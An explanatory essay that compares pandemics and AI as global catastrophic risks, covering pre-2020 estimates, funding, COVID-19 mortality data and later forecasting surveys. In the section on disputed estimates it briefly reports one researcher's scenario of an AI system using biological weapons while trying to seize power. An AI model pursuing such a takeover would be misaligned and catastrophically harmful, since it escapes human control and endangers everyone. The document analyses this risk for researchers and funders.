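# How COVID-19 changed the comparison between pandemic and AI risk priorities

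## How did pandemics and AI compare as global risks before COVID-19?

Researchers of global catastrophic risk study events that could kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation. For years, many of them have ranked pandemics, especially those caused by people, and artificial intelligence (AI) capable enough to take control of the future away from humans among the greatest dangers. Donors and researchers have to choose between the two because their money and time are limited. COVID-19, which the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, provided much new evidence about pandemics and some about how societies might handle AI. How much that evidence should have changed the comparison depends on how the two risks compared in 2019.

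### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. The second category includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent global tyranny.

A global catastrophe is a smaller event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or roughly 780 million people at the 2020 population. Definitions vary. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths. *For the Good of the Globe* adopts a definition of biological catastrophe without a number, as a sudden disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. Gregory Lewis's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours as COVID-19 was spreading, uses 10% of the population, based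 on the guess that only disasters at the upper limit of recorded history begin to threaten civilisation.

Specialists sort pandemics by how they start. A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen reaches people without anyone's error or intent, an accidental one when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or factory, and a deliberate one with an attack. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* describes the traditional defences as public health measures against natural outbreaks, laboratory safety rules against accidents, and security and disarmament measures against attacks. Below, "biosecurity" refers to all of this work, but mainly to its most extreme end. An engineered pandemic, whose pathogen people have deliberately modified or designed, can start by accident as well as by attack. For example, scientists doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties,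 might make a virus more transmissible to study it and then lose control of it.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Most longtermist funders came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

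### How funders compare causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability (or "solvability"). The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into arithmetic. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets, since the first people to arrive take the best opportunities and later ones achieve less. Written as ratios, the three multiply together and the middle terms cancel:

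good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Because causes differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. A problem that receives $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 billion gets 2.

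The evidence from COVID-19 bears on scale, tractability and neglectedness in different ways. The death rate and the conclusions forecasters drew from the pandemic are evidence about scale, meaning how likely a pandemic is to reach the size that worries longtermists. The performance of governments and health agencies also matters for scale, since weak defences make any outbreak worse. It matters for tractability too, because money achieves less when it passes through a failing institution. The speed of the vaccines and the record of small funders and volunteers are mostly evidence about tractability. The dispute over the virus's origin affects the scale of accidental risk, and the way scientists conducted it is a test of whether a field can police itself, which also matters for AI. Otherwise, the pandemic is relevant to AI by analogy. Whether a disaster prompts action and whether restrictions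 provoke a backlash both bear on how tractable AI policy would be. Neglectedness depends on what governments and donors chose to spend afterwards.

### The estimates of 2008 and 2020

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarises an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 5%, compared with 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.

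The other well-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a book by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford who helped found effective altruism. It came out in March 2020, but Ord recalled in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that the text was already final when the outbreak began in late 2019. In the book, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human values), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones.

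| Risk | Sandberg and Bostrom: at least 1 million dead by 2100 | At least 1 billion dead by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 | Ord, *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 (about 3%) |
| AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| All risks together | not asked | not asked | 19% | 1 in 6 (about 17%) |

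Ord explained the reasoning in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The figure for natural pandemics has the firmest support. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. Ord concluded from the survival record that it is below 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument fits pandemics imperfectly because conditions have changed since prehistory. People now travel faster and spread disease further, but they also have antibiotics, quarantine and the germ theory of disease. Ord thought it hard to say how these changes balance out and left natural pandemics at about the level of other natural risks.

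No such record exists for engineered pandemics. Ord rated them some 300 times more dangerous than natural ones because people could cause them deliberately. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a cult bent on killing everyone would aim for the harm itself. Ord assigned little of the 1 in 30 risk to leaks from gain-of-function research, reasoning that such experiments make a pathogen somewhat worse than its wild relatives, not thousands of times worse.

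He estimated a 10% risk from AI by multiplying two judgements, neither of which came from data. He put the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century at 50%, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%.

Ord described all of these as subjective, order-of-magnitude estimates, and published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject and call the risks only "serious" or "severe". In the caption to his table, he says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Some readers found even that too confident. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA, a researcher at the time, argued that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may remain appropriate after years of study. Ord's figure for AI is exactly three times his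 figure for engineered pandemics, so the book's ranking of the two is within its own stated margin of error.

The 2008 survey adds little support. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating its results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Respondents also gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of ending humanity, the same as AI. The two sets of numbers are not strongly independent, since both come from a small community whose members read and influence one another.

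In the survey, the order depends on the size of the disaster. The median estimates put engineered pandemics above AI at a million deaths and at a billion, but below AI at extinction. The medians for AI are identical at a billion deaths and at extinction, which suggests that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the extinction figure is a fifth of the billion-death figure, and for natural pandemics it is a hundredth. Someone who cares mainly about deaths in this century could therefore prioritise pandemics, while a longtermist would lean towards AI, and more strongly the more confident they are that survivors would rebuild. Lewis made this point for 80,000 Hours, noting that a plague that killed 99% of people would leave around 78 million, more than were alive during most of prehistory. If that many survivors would recover, then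 most of the catastrophic risk from biology is not existential.

Attempts to work from historical data gave much lower numbers for pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from laboratory accidents, terrorist attacks and wars, and their highest model implied a chance of extinction of about 0.014% per century, less than a hundredth of the survey's 2%. They called their models conservative, because past data cannot capture technology that makes advanced weapons cheap, and they still concluded that reducing the risk was good value. The gap is a measure of how much of the pandemic estimate, like the AI one, rested on expectations about technology to come. (Critics later pressed this point against Ord's figure.)

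Ord put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if the world carried on as before. He halved it because he expected people to respond as the dangers became clear, partly through near misses that "wake us up". This matters for COVID-19 because his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics already included a guess about how humanity would react to a warning.

### The two fields in 2019

Pandemics had a record of catastrophes, and AI had no comparable one. By the estimates Lewis used, the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population and the 1918 influenza killed between 2.5% and 5%. States had also deliberately tried to make disease worse. In most years of the twentieth century, at least one government was running an offensive biological weapons programme, and the Soviet Union continued a vast one after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such programmes.

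A large professional field had developed to address biological threats. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) describe how American governments of both parties built defences after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, from vaccine stockpiles to support for local hospitals. The Global Health Security Agenda, launched in 2014, brought together more than 64 countries and organisations, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit). The US government alone planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while worldwide spending on AI safety was tens of millions of dollars a year.

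Little of that money was for the worst cases. Lewis guessed that biosecurity spending was worth about $1 billion a year after adjusting for how well it addressed catastrophic risks, and noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had around three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Ord estimated in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks in general.

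Effective altruists spent about as much on biosecurity as on AI before COVID-19, but far more of them worked on AI. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated, very roughly, that the movement spent $41 million on biosecurity and $40 million on AI in 2019, each about a tenth of its total. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a September 2019 grant of about $20 million over three years to that centre, a leading one in biosecurity policy. Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the movement's money, had also funded NTI to develop an index of how well countries had prepared for outbreaks. But 18% of the movement's most engaged members were working on AI, compared with 4% on biosecurity, and its leaders wanted the gap to widen. At a 2020 meeting that drew heavily on longtermist organisations, they put the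 ideal share of money and labour at 28% for AI and 9% for biosecurity. A similar survey in 2019 had found much the same.

Under the scoring system, AI's advantage came mostly from neglectedness. The difference between $1 billion a year and some tens of millions adds between two and four points on neglectedness, while a threefold difference in existential risk adds about one point on scale. Tractability, if anything, favored biosecurity. Lewis thought AI probably posed the greater overall risk, but he saw more "shovel-ready" work in biosecurity and few people there whose main concern was the very worst outcomes. He advised giving biosecurity a lower priority than AI, though not so much lower that someone with a background in biology should switch.

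### Changing a risk and revealing one

An event like COVID-19 can alter such a comparison by changing the size of a risk or by changing what people know about it. Ord illustrated this distinction in his 2024 talk with the example of climate change. Countries had cut their expected emissions, which lowered the danger. Over the same years, climate scientists narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This evidence also made extreme warming less likely, though nothing about the climate had changed. Ord called that shift "not causal, but evidential" and added that both kinds of change happen with other risks.

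COVID-19 both changed the risk from pandemics and provided evidence about how high it had already been. The first successful mRNA vaccines gave the world a new tool, which changed the risk from later pandemics but not the risk from AI. The failings that Ord saw in the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been decades old. One hypothesis he repeated is that their skills had declined from lack of use, in which case the pandemic only exposed the failings. How institutions behave in a fast-moving emergency matters for both pandemics and AI. If they had long been weaker than people assumed, both risks were higher in 2019 than anyone relying on those institutions had reason to think.

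## What does COVID-19's death rate say about pandemics that could end civilisation?

COVID-19 killed about 20 million people, or a quarter of one per cent of humanity. A global catastrophe is defined as killing at least 10%, which is about 40 times as many. Some people conclude that real diseases fall far short of the ones longtermists fear, since COVID-19 was the worst outbreak of respiratory disease in a century. Others think the world was lucky that the virus was fairly mild, and that the next one may be worse.

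### How deadly COVID-19 was

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths between 2020 and 2023. Many more people died without being tested, often in countries that do not register most deaths. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected without a pandemic. According to Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*, a common method is to project the expected number from 2015–2019 records and subtract it from the actual number. The result includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed. Restrictions also lowered it by preventing some deaths, for example from influenza or road accidents.

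WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020–2023. Almost half came in 2021, when deaths worldwide were 17.9% above the expected level. WHO's earlier estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone was 14.9 million (95% interval 13.3 to 16.6 million). *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives 18.0 million for the four years (17.2 to 18.7 million), but counts only deaths from the disease itself. *The Economist*'s model implies a toll two to four times the reported one, or roughly 14 to 28 million. The range is wide because many countries have no usable records. Even 28 million would be less than 0.4% of humanity, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with a global catastrophe.

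The infection fatality rate is harder to measure, since most infections went unrecorded. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) used more than 2,000 antibody surveys, which show how many people in a population have had the virus, and matched each one to an estimate of total COVID-19 deaths in the same place as of nine days after the survey ended. The median rate across 190 countries and territories was 0.47% in April 2020. It fell to 0.31% by January 2021, before vaccines could have had much effect, which suggests that treatment improved. Rates differed more than thirtyfold between countries. Portugal had the highest rate in July 2020, at 2.1%, though the uncertainty interval runs from 0.9% to 4.4%.

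COVID-19's death rate varied mostly with age. It was lowest at age 7, at 0.0023%, and rose to 0.06% at 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90. From early adulthood on, the risk doubled about every seven years. Differences in age structure accounted for about three quarters of the variation in death rates among the countries with the best data.

The rate then fell much further. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ward, Fyles and colleagues, 2024) tracked it in England using large surveys that tested people whether or not they felt ill. The rate peaked at 0.97% in January 2021 and was about 0.10% by February 2023. Ward, Fyles and colleagues attribute the decline to vaccination, immunity from earlier infections, better care and changes in who was catching the virus. In Austria, *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers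 needed to vaccinate* puts the overall rate for 2024 at 0.048%. A fatality rate therefore depends on the population as well as the pathogen. For a new disease, the relevant figure is the one from 2020, when almost nobody had immunity.

### The distance to a catastrophe, and to extinction

A pandemic that infected 70% of people would need an infection fatality rate of about 14% (10% ÷ 70%) to kill 10% of humanity. That is about 30 times the median country's COVID-19 rate in April 2020. An infected 86-year-old faced a 14% risk of death that year. For a global catastrophe, that would have to be the average risk across infected people of all ages, including children.

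Deaths would also have stayed far below the threshold if the world's population had been older. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, and its infection fatality rate in July 2020 was 1.75%. If 70% of people worldwide had caught the virus and died at that rate, it would have killed about 1.2% of the population, or some 95 million people. This is an eighth of the threshold, although it leaves out the extra deaths from hospitals collapsing under so many cases.

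A pandemic would probably have to kill more than 10% of people to end civilisation. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and Ord concluded in *The Precipice* that civilisation there faltered and then recovered. But this evidence comes from farming societies, and nobody knows whether a modern economy, with its long supply chains and specialised jobs, would cope better or worse with similar losses.

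Extinction is harder still to cause, because even the deadliest pathogen kills only the people it infects. A disease that infected 70% of humanity and killed everyone it infected would leave 2.3 billion survivors. In a critical response to Ord's book, James Fodor took 7,000 people as a rough minimum for the species to recover. On that assumption, more than 99.9999% of humanity would have to die. The disease would have to reach remote islands, isolated communities, people who had shut themselves away, and countries that had closed their borders in time.

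*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) notes that China, New Zealand, Australia and Japan had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, because their precautions prevented more deaths than the pandemic caused. This suggests that whole countries can keep out a highly contagious respiratory virus for a long time, and a deadlier disease would give them far more reason to try. The strategy has limits, though, since deaths in China rose sharply once the government dropped its controls in December 2022.

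### What one pandemic reveals about the worst ones

The death tolls of epidemics have a heavy-tailed distribution. Most outbreaks are small, and a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. In a distribution like this, a single mid-sized epidemic provides very little information about the largest ones.

COVID-19's death rate is weak evidence about the chance of a far deadlier pandemic. Suppose one person believes that 1 in 100 serious pandemics kills at least a tenth of humanity, and another believes it is 1 in 1,000. Then a pandemic kills 0.25%. The first person had given a death toll below 10% a 99% chance, and the second had given it a 99.9% chance, so the odds between their views shift towards the second by less than 1% (0.999 ÷ 0.99). If the pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity, the odds would have shifted tenfold towards the first. Pandemics that fall short of catastrophe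 can therefore lower the estimated chance of a catastrophic one only very slowly, and it would take hundreds of them to settle this disagreement.

Small samples also tend to make people underestimate the rarest and largest events, because a short record usually lacks them. For example, when Madhav and colleagues fitted a distribution to outbreaks of the virus family that includes Ebola, it shifted towards larger outbreaks as the record grew. They could not tell how much of the shift came from having more data and how much from outbreaks getting worse.

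Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) tried to get around the problem with longer records. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, they compiled a worldwide dataset of epidemics since 1600, including plague, smallpox, cholera, typhus and new influenza viruses, but left out outbreaks that medicine could counter at once. According to Medical Xpress' *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought* (2021), they put the chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's impact at about 2% in any year, and of one like the 1918 influenza at 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. Based on how often new pathogens have emerged in the past 50 years, they also expected new outbreaks to become about three times as likely over the next few decades.

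The form of the distribution matters more here than the headline figure. Marani and colleagues found that the sizes of epidemics follow a generalised Pareto distribution with an exponent of −0.71. In the far tail, this means that the chance of an epidemic larger than some size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−0.71:

- an epidemic 10 times larger is about 5 times rarer (10^0.71 ≈ 5);
- an epidemic 40 times larger is about 14 times rarer (40^0.71 ≈ 14).

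If an event like COVID-19 has a 2% chance each year, then one that killed a tenth of humanity would have about a 0.15% chance each year, or 14% a century. Few people in the field would accept a number that high for natural pandemics. It is also mathematically doubtful, because a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 0 and −1 has an infinite average, while real deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Above some death toll, the probability must fall faster than the distribution predicts, but we cannot tell from the data where this begins.

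In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues used the same extrapolation to estimate that a pandemic killing most of the global population would now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. Medical Xpress described this as a pandemic that could eliminate all human life, which is a much stronger claim, and noted that the figure did not appear in the published paper. The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the survival record that Ord used. At that rate, humanity would have faced an average of about 17 such pandemics over some 200,000 years, and the chance of facing none would have been around 1 in 17 million. The figure could be right for extinction only if modern conditions have made natural pandemics far more dangerous than they used to be.

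Madhav and colleagues, most of whom worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, instead used a computer model to simulate outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses around the world. The outbreaks spread through realistic populations and travel networks while governments and health systems responded. The team simulated 100,000 versions of "next year" and counted how often each death toll occurred. An event as deadly as COVID-19 had a 2–3% chance each year, which gives even odds of another within about 25 years. A toll of 22 million, close to WHO's figure for COVID-19, was a 1-in-35-year event, and a toll of 220 million was a 1-in-1,000-year event.

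The two studies give similar estimates of how often pandemics the size of COVID-19 occur, but different ones for larger pandemics. A pandemic that kills 220 million people is nearly 30 times rarer than one that kills 22 million in the simulations, but only about 5 times rarer on the Pareto curve. Even 220 million is less than 3% of humanity, so the estimates diverge well below the threshold for a global catastrophe. Madhav and colleagues warn that their model is least reliable for the largest pandemics, in which societies might respond far more forcefully than the model assumes, or might collapse. They also call their results a lower bound, because they excluded attacks, laboratory accidents and diseases unknown to science. Outsiders cannot fully check their work because much of the data and code is proprietary.

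### A fitted curve for extinction

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cause comparisons on the effective altruism movement's online forum, applied the historical method to extinction in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*. He extended Marani and colleagues' data to cover 1500–2023 and calculated the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year. He then fitted Pareto curves to the worst years to estimate the chance that the share would reach 100%. The estimate depended almost entirely on how many years he included in the fit.

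| Years included in the fit | Chance of extinction per year | Equivalent per century |
|---|---|---|
| All with at least 0.202% of humanity dying | 0.0206% | 2% |
| All with at least 1.31% dying | 0.0823% | 8% |
| The six worst (at least 7.30%) | 0.0000976% | 0.01% |
| The three worst (at least 7.39%) | 0.00107% | 0.1% |
| The two worst (at least 10.1%) | 1.46 × 10⁻³⁴ | effectively zero |

Grilo's earlier, similar analyses of wars and terrorist attacks gave astronomically low chances of extinction, but he could not conclude the same from the pandemic data. He thought two data points were too few to support the last row.

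The fit cannot show much more than that. Its six worst years all fall between 1519 and 1548, when European diseases reached the Americas. One commenter objected that those epidemics struck people long isolated from a much larger population with many diseases adapted to humans, and that no such isolation exists today. Grilo also had to guess how many deaths the early records missed. He took his correction from data on wars, and it multiplies the recorded deaths of 1520 by almost 16. Without it, the worst year in the dataset would have a death toll of about 0.7% of humanity instead of 10.3%.

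Another commenter had fitted the same dataset with a power law that bends downwards for the most severe pandemics. This curve matched the record well and gave much lower probabilities of extreme pandemics, because the record contains fewer very severe ones than a pure power law predicts. Grilo replied that he thought the Pareto distribution was worth examining, but not necessarily correct. He personally guessed that the annual chance of a natural pandemic causing extinction was below 1 in 10 billion, millions of times lower than the highest figure in his table.

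### Do deadlier viruses spread less?

One biological argument for a low ceiling on pandemic deaths is that viruses which quickly kill or incapacitate their hosts have less time to spread, so the deadliest strains should lose out to milder ones. Fodor relied partly on this argument, reasoning that a pathogen with a fatality rate of 99% or more would probably make people ill so soon that others could quarantine them.

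SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, gives this idea little support within the range of severity its variants covered. Ward and colleagues collect comparisons of these variants. Alpha carried a 73% higher risk of death than the original virus and still displaced it in the UK. Delta carried an 85% higher risk of hospital admission than Alpha and displaced it too. Omicron then displaced Delta and was almost three times less likely to put people in hospital.

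People mostly pass on SARS-CoV-2 shortly before they feel ill and in the first days afterwards, while those who die usually do so weeks later, so their deaths barely reduce its spread. Even if people who will die infected nobody, a low fatality rate would have little effect. If each carrier of a virus would otherwise infect three others, a 1% fatality rate would lower the average number of people each carrier infects from 3 to 2.97. A 14% fatality rate, the rate needed for a global catastrophe, would lower it to about 2.6, and the epidemic would still grow quickly. The average would drop below one, causing the outbreak to die out, only at fatality rates above two thirds.

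The trade-off may therefore protect humanity from extinction better than it protects against a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. People also take more care when a disease frightens them, which adds some protection whatever the scale of the disaster. But a pandemic virus won't necessarily become milder. England's fatality rate fell after January 2021 largely because of vaccines and immunity, and the fall began while Alpha, one of the more severe variants, was dominant.

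### The dispute over high estimates

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), the best-known critic of longtermist figures for biological risk, examined Ord's estimates of existential risk from natural pandemics (1 in 10,000) and engineered ones (1 in 30) and found too little argument for either. On natural pandemics, he observed that the evidence Ord cites, from the fossil record to the recovery after the Black Death, points towards safety. He wrote that although COVID-19 was devastating, nobody believes that 10,000 random "re-rolls" of it would produce even one existential catastrophe.

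A commenter replied that instead of repeating COVID-19, Thorstad should have imagined 10,000 natural pandemics, each from a different pathogen, and asked how many would kill more than half of those infected. COVID-19 had a fatality rate far below 5%, so repeating it with different luck would never end civilisation. The reply is correct, since the heavy tail implies that COVID-19 was one mild case from a wide range. But it doesn't support Ord's number, because the commenter admitted to not knowing how many of the 10,000 would be that deadly, and the number can't be determined from the historical record or the simulations. Thorstad's example fails, but he is still right that 1 in 10,000 is a guess and that the true figure could be many orders of magnitude lower.

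On engineered pandemics, Thorstad cited a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, commissioned by the US government in 2014, in which the largest modelled death toll was 80 million. He quoted an expert on the Soviet weapons programme who judged that, after 20 years, it had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. He also cited researchers who consider mass-casualty bioterrorism much less likely than popular accounts suggest. A commenter objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today. That is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but there can be no empirical evidence about 2085 yet, so the figure of 1 in 30 rests on a forecast about technology.

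Fodor reached a similar view by breaking the risk into steps. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be biologically possible, and people must have the technology to make it. Someone must want to use it and manage to do so undetected. Public health measures and medicine must then both fail in every country, because one country that protected itself would be enough to prevent extinction. Fodor thought most of these steps unlikely, so the chance of all of them happening would be very low. But the steps are not independent, because a group capable of making such a pathogen would probably also think about how to defeat the response to it. Fodor also claimed that medicine will advance faster than the means of attack, but this forecast is no better supported than Ord's.

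Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that extrapolated from historical attacks and accidents, now works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving. He assumes that over 99% of the biological risk of extinction comes from technology and less than 1% from nature. Like Ord, he bases this on natural selection and humanity's long survival. He has come to think direct extinction is unlikely even from exotic biological threats. A disease that spreads only from person to person might not be able to cause it, because people could survive by keeping their distance. He expects most of the existential risk to be indirect. A pandemic might kill so many people that survivors could not rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use biological weapons while trying to seize power. The second catastrophe would count towards both the pandemic risk and the AI risk that funders are comparing.

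Snyder-Beattie's view is difficult to reconcile with the simulations for smaller disasters. He expects technology to dominate to roughly the same degree, though with less confidence, in any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 0.6% chance each year of a natural respiratory pandemic that large. If natural pandemics made up only 1% of the total, the chance of an engineered one that large would be about 60% a year, which is absurd. Even a natural share of 10% would imply more than 5% a year. Either the simulations greatly overstate the chance of large natural pandemics, or nature remains a major source of disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and technology dominates only among larger ones.

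### How far the estimates should move

COVID-19 should end any belief that a natural pandemic of its size is nearly impossible, but it doesn't establish how often such pandemics occur. It was the only respiratory pandemic on that scale in the century after 1918. The chance of exactly one such event in a century is about 37% at a rate of 1% a year and about 20% at 2.5%. The evidence for a rate of 2–3% a year comes from the longer record and the simulations, and someone who already accepted those had little to learn from the death toll. COVID-19 should also barely change estimates of the chance that a natural pandemic ends civilisation. The death of 0.25% of humanity is no reason to revise a 2019 estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, or one a thousand times lower.

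COVID-19's death rate is close to irrelevant to the risk from engineered pandemics. In both main accounts of the virus's origin, natural spread from animals and a laboratory accident, nobody was trying to kill as many people as possible. Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics depend on what future technology will allow, who will have access to it and how well defences work, and the lethality of SARS-CoV-2 is not evidence about any of these.

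COVID-19's death toll therefore gives longtermists no reason to change their 2019 ranking of AI above pandemics. It matters more to people who mainly want to prevent deaths in this century. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill 2.5 million people a year on average, mostly in rare events larger than COVID-19. That is a strong reason to prepare for pandemics even if none could threaten civilisation.

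## Did experts and forecasters change their estimates after COVID-19?

No published survey appears to have asked the same people about catastrophic pandemics before 2020 and again afterwards. The only available comparisons are between different groups, who answered different questions about disasters of different sizes. Some of the gaps between their answers are very large, but most have explanations unrelated to COVID-19.

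### The missing baseline

The estimates available when the pandemic began varied too much to serve as a baseline. Aird (2020) collected them in a public database, last updated in May of that year. For engineered pandemics over the coming century, they include Fodor's 0.0002% (for extinction alone) and Ord's 3%, which differ by a factor of more than 15,000. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that anyone who asked him a second time would get completely different figures. With estimates this unstable, a moderate change after COVID-19 would be undetectable.

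The closest to a continuous record is Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, which opened on the public forecasting website in October 2018 and asks about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the ​series' creator, Tamay, lists the combined forecasts from around 2021 as 4.18% for biotechnology and 3.99% for AI. By September 2023, biotechnology had fallen to 1.52% and AI had risen to 6.16%. The AI forecast had doubled since June 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

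If COVID-19 made these forecasters more worried about engineered pathogens, the worry did not last. But people join and leave the site freely, so the later figures partly reflect a different group of people. Forecasters also have little incentive to be careful with a question that closes in 2100, and they can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

The pandemic's effect is easier to see in forecasts of more ordinary pandemics. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, put the chance of a major natural pandemic within ten years at 22%, combining individual forecasts of 10% to 30%. Its reference point was the four it counted in the past century (COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968). Four in 100 years implies a chance of 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%, over the next decade. Without COVID-19, the same calculation would give 26%. COVID-19 therefore raised the historical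 rate by a third, and the ten-year chance it implies by about a quarter. Nobody can do this calculation for a modern pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, because none has happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed forecasts since the pandemic come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who had proven records of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They made forecasts alone, wrote down their reasons, and then tried to persuade one another in teams. Because forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers scored the long-range answers partly by how well each person predicted what the others would say.

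The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave them 3%. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. The two groups' medians for a catastrophe from natural pathogens were close, at 1% and 0.85%.

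Superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed mainly about how bad an engineered pandemic could get. If the medians are taken at face value, superforecasters expected about one in 80 engineered catastrophes to end in extinction, while biorisk experts expected one in three. The experts' ratio is surprisingly high, given that even Snyder-Beattie, who works on these risks full-time, considers direct extinction unlikely.

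Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Both groups therefore expected a substantial share of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, as respondents to the 2008 survey had.

Superforecasters in the tournament ranked biorisk last among the three human-caused dangers. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, AI 2.13%, and all pathogens together 1.8%. For extinction, they put AI at 0.38%, nuclear war at 0.074%, and pathogens at 0.012%. Williams reports that every group of experts also ranked biorisk lowest, a striking result two years after a pandemic that killed millions, though the superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe from pathogens only slightly below that from AI.

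The pathogen figures are also the weakest in the tournament. The organisers worried that teams debating how a virus might kill everyone could produce information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They therefore asked the questions about the worst pathogen outcomes only in the opening and closing surveys, where nobody had to give reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, answered the opening survey. Only seven answered the closing one, which supplied the published medians, so each median is the fourth-highest of seven answers.

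Between the two surveys, both groups lowered their estimates of extinction risk from natural pathogens about tenfold. Superforecasters did the same for engineered pathogens, while experts raised theirs slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts do not explain it. If a few months of forecasting and discussion can move a median tenfold, a tenfold gap between a 2019 estimate and a 2022 estimate does not prove that COVID-19 changed anyone's mind.

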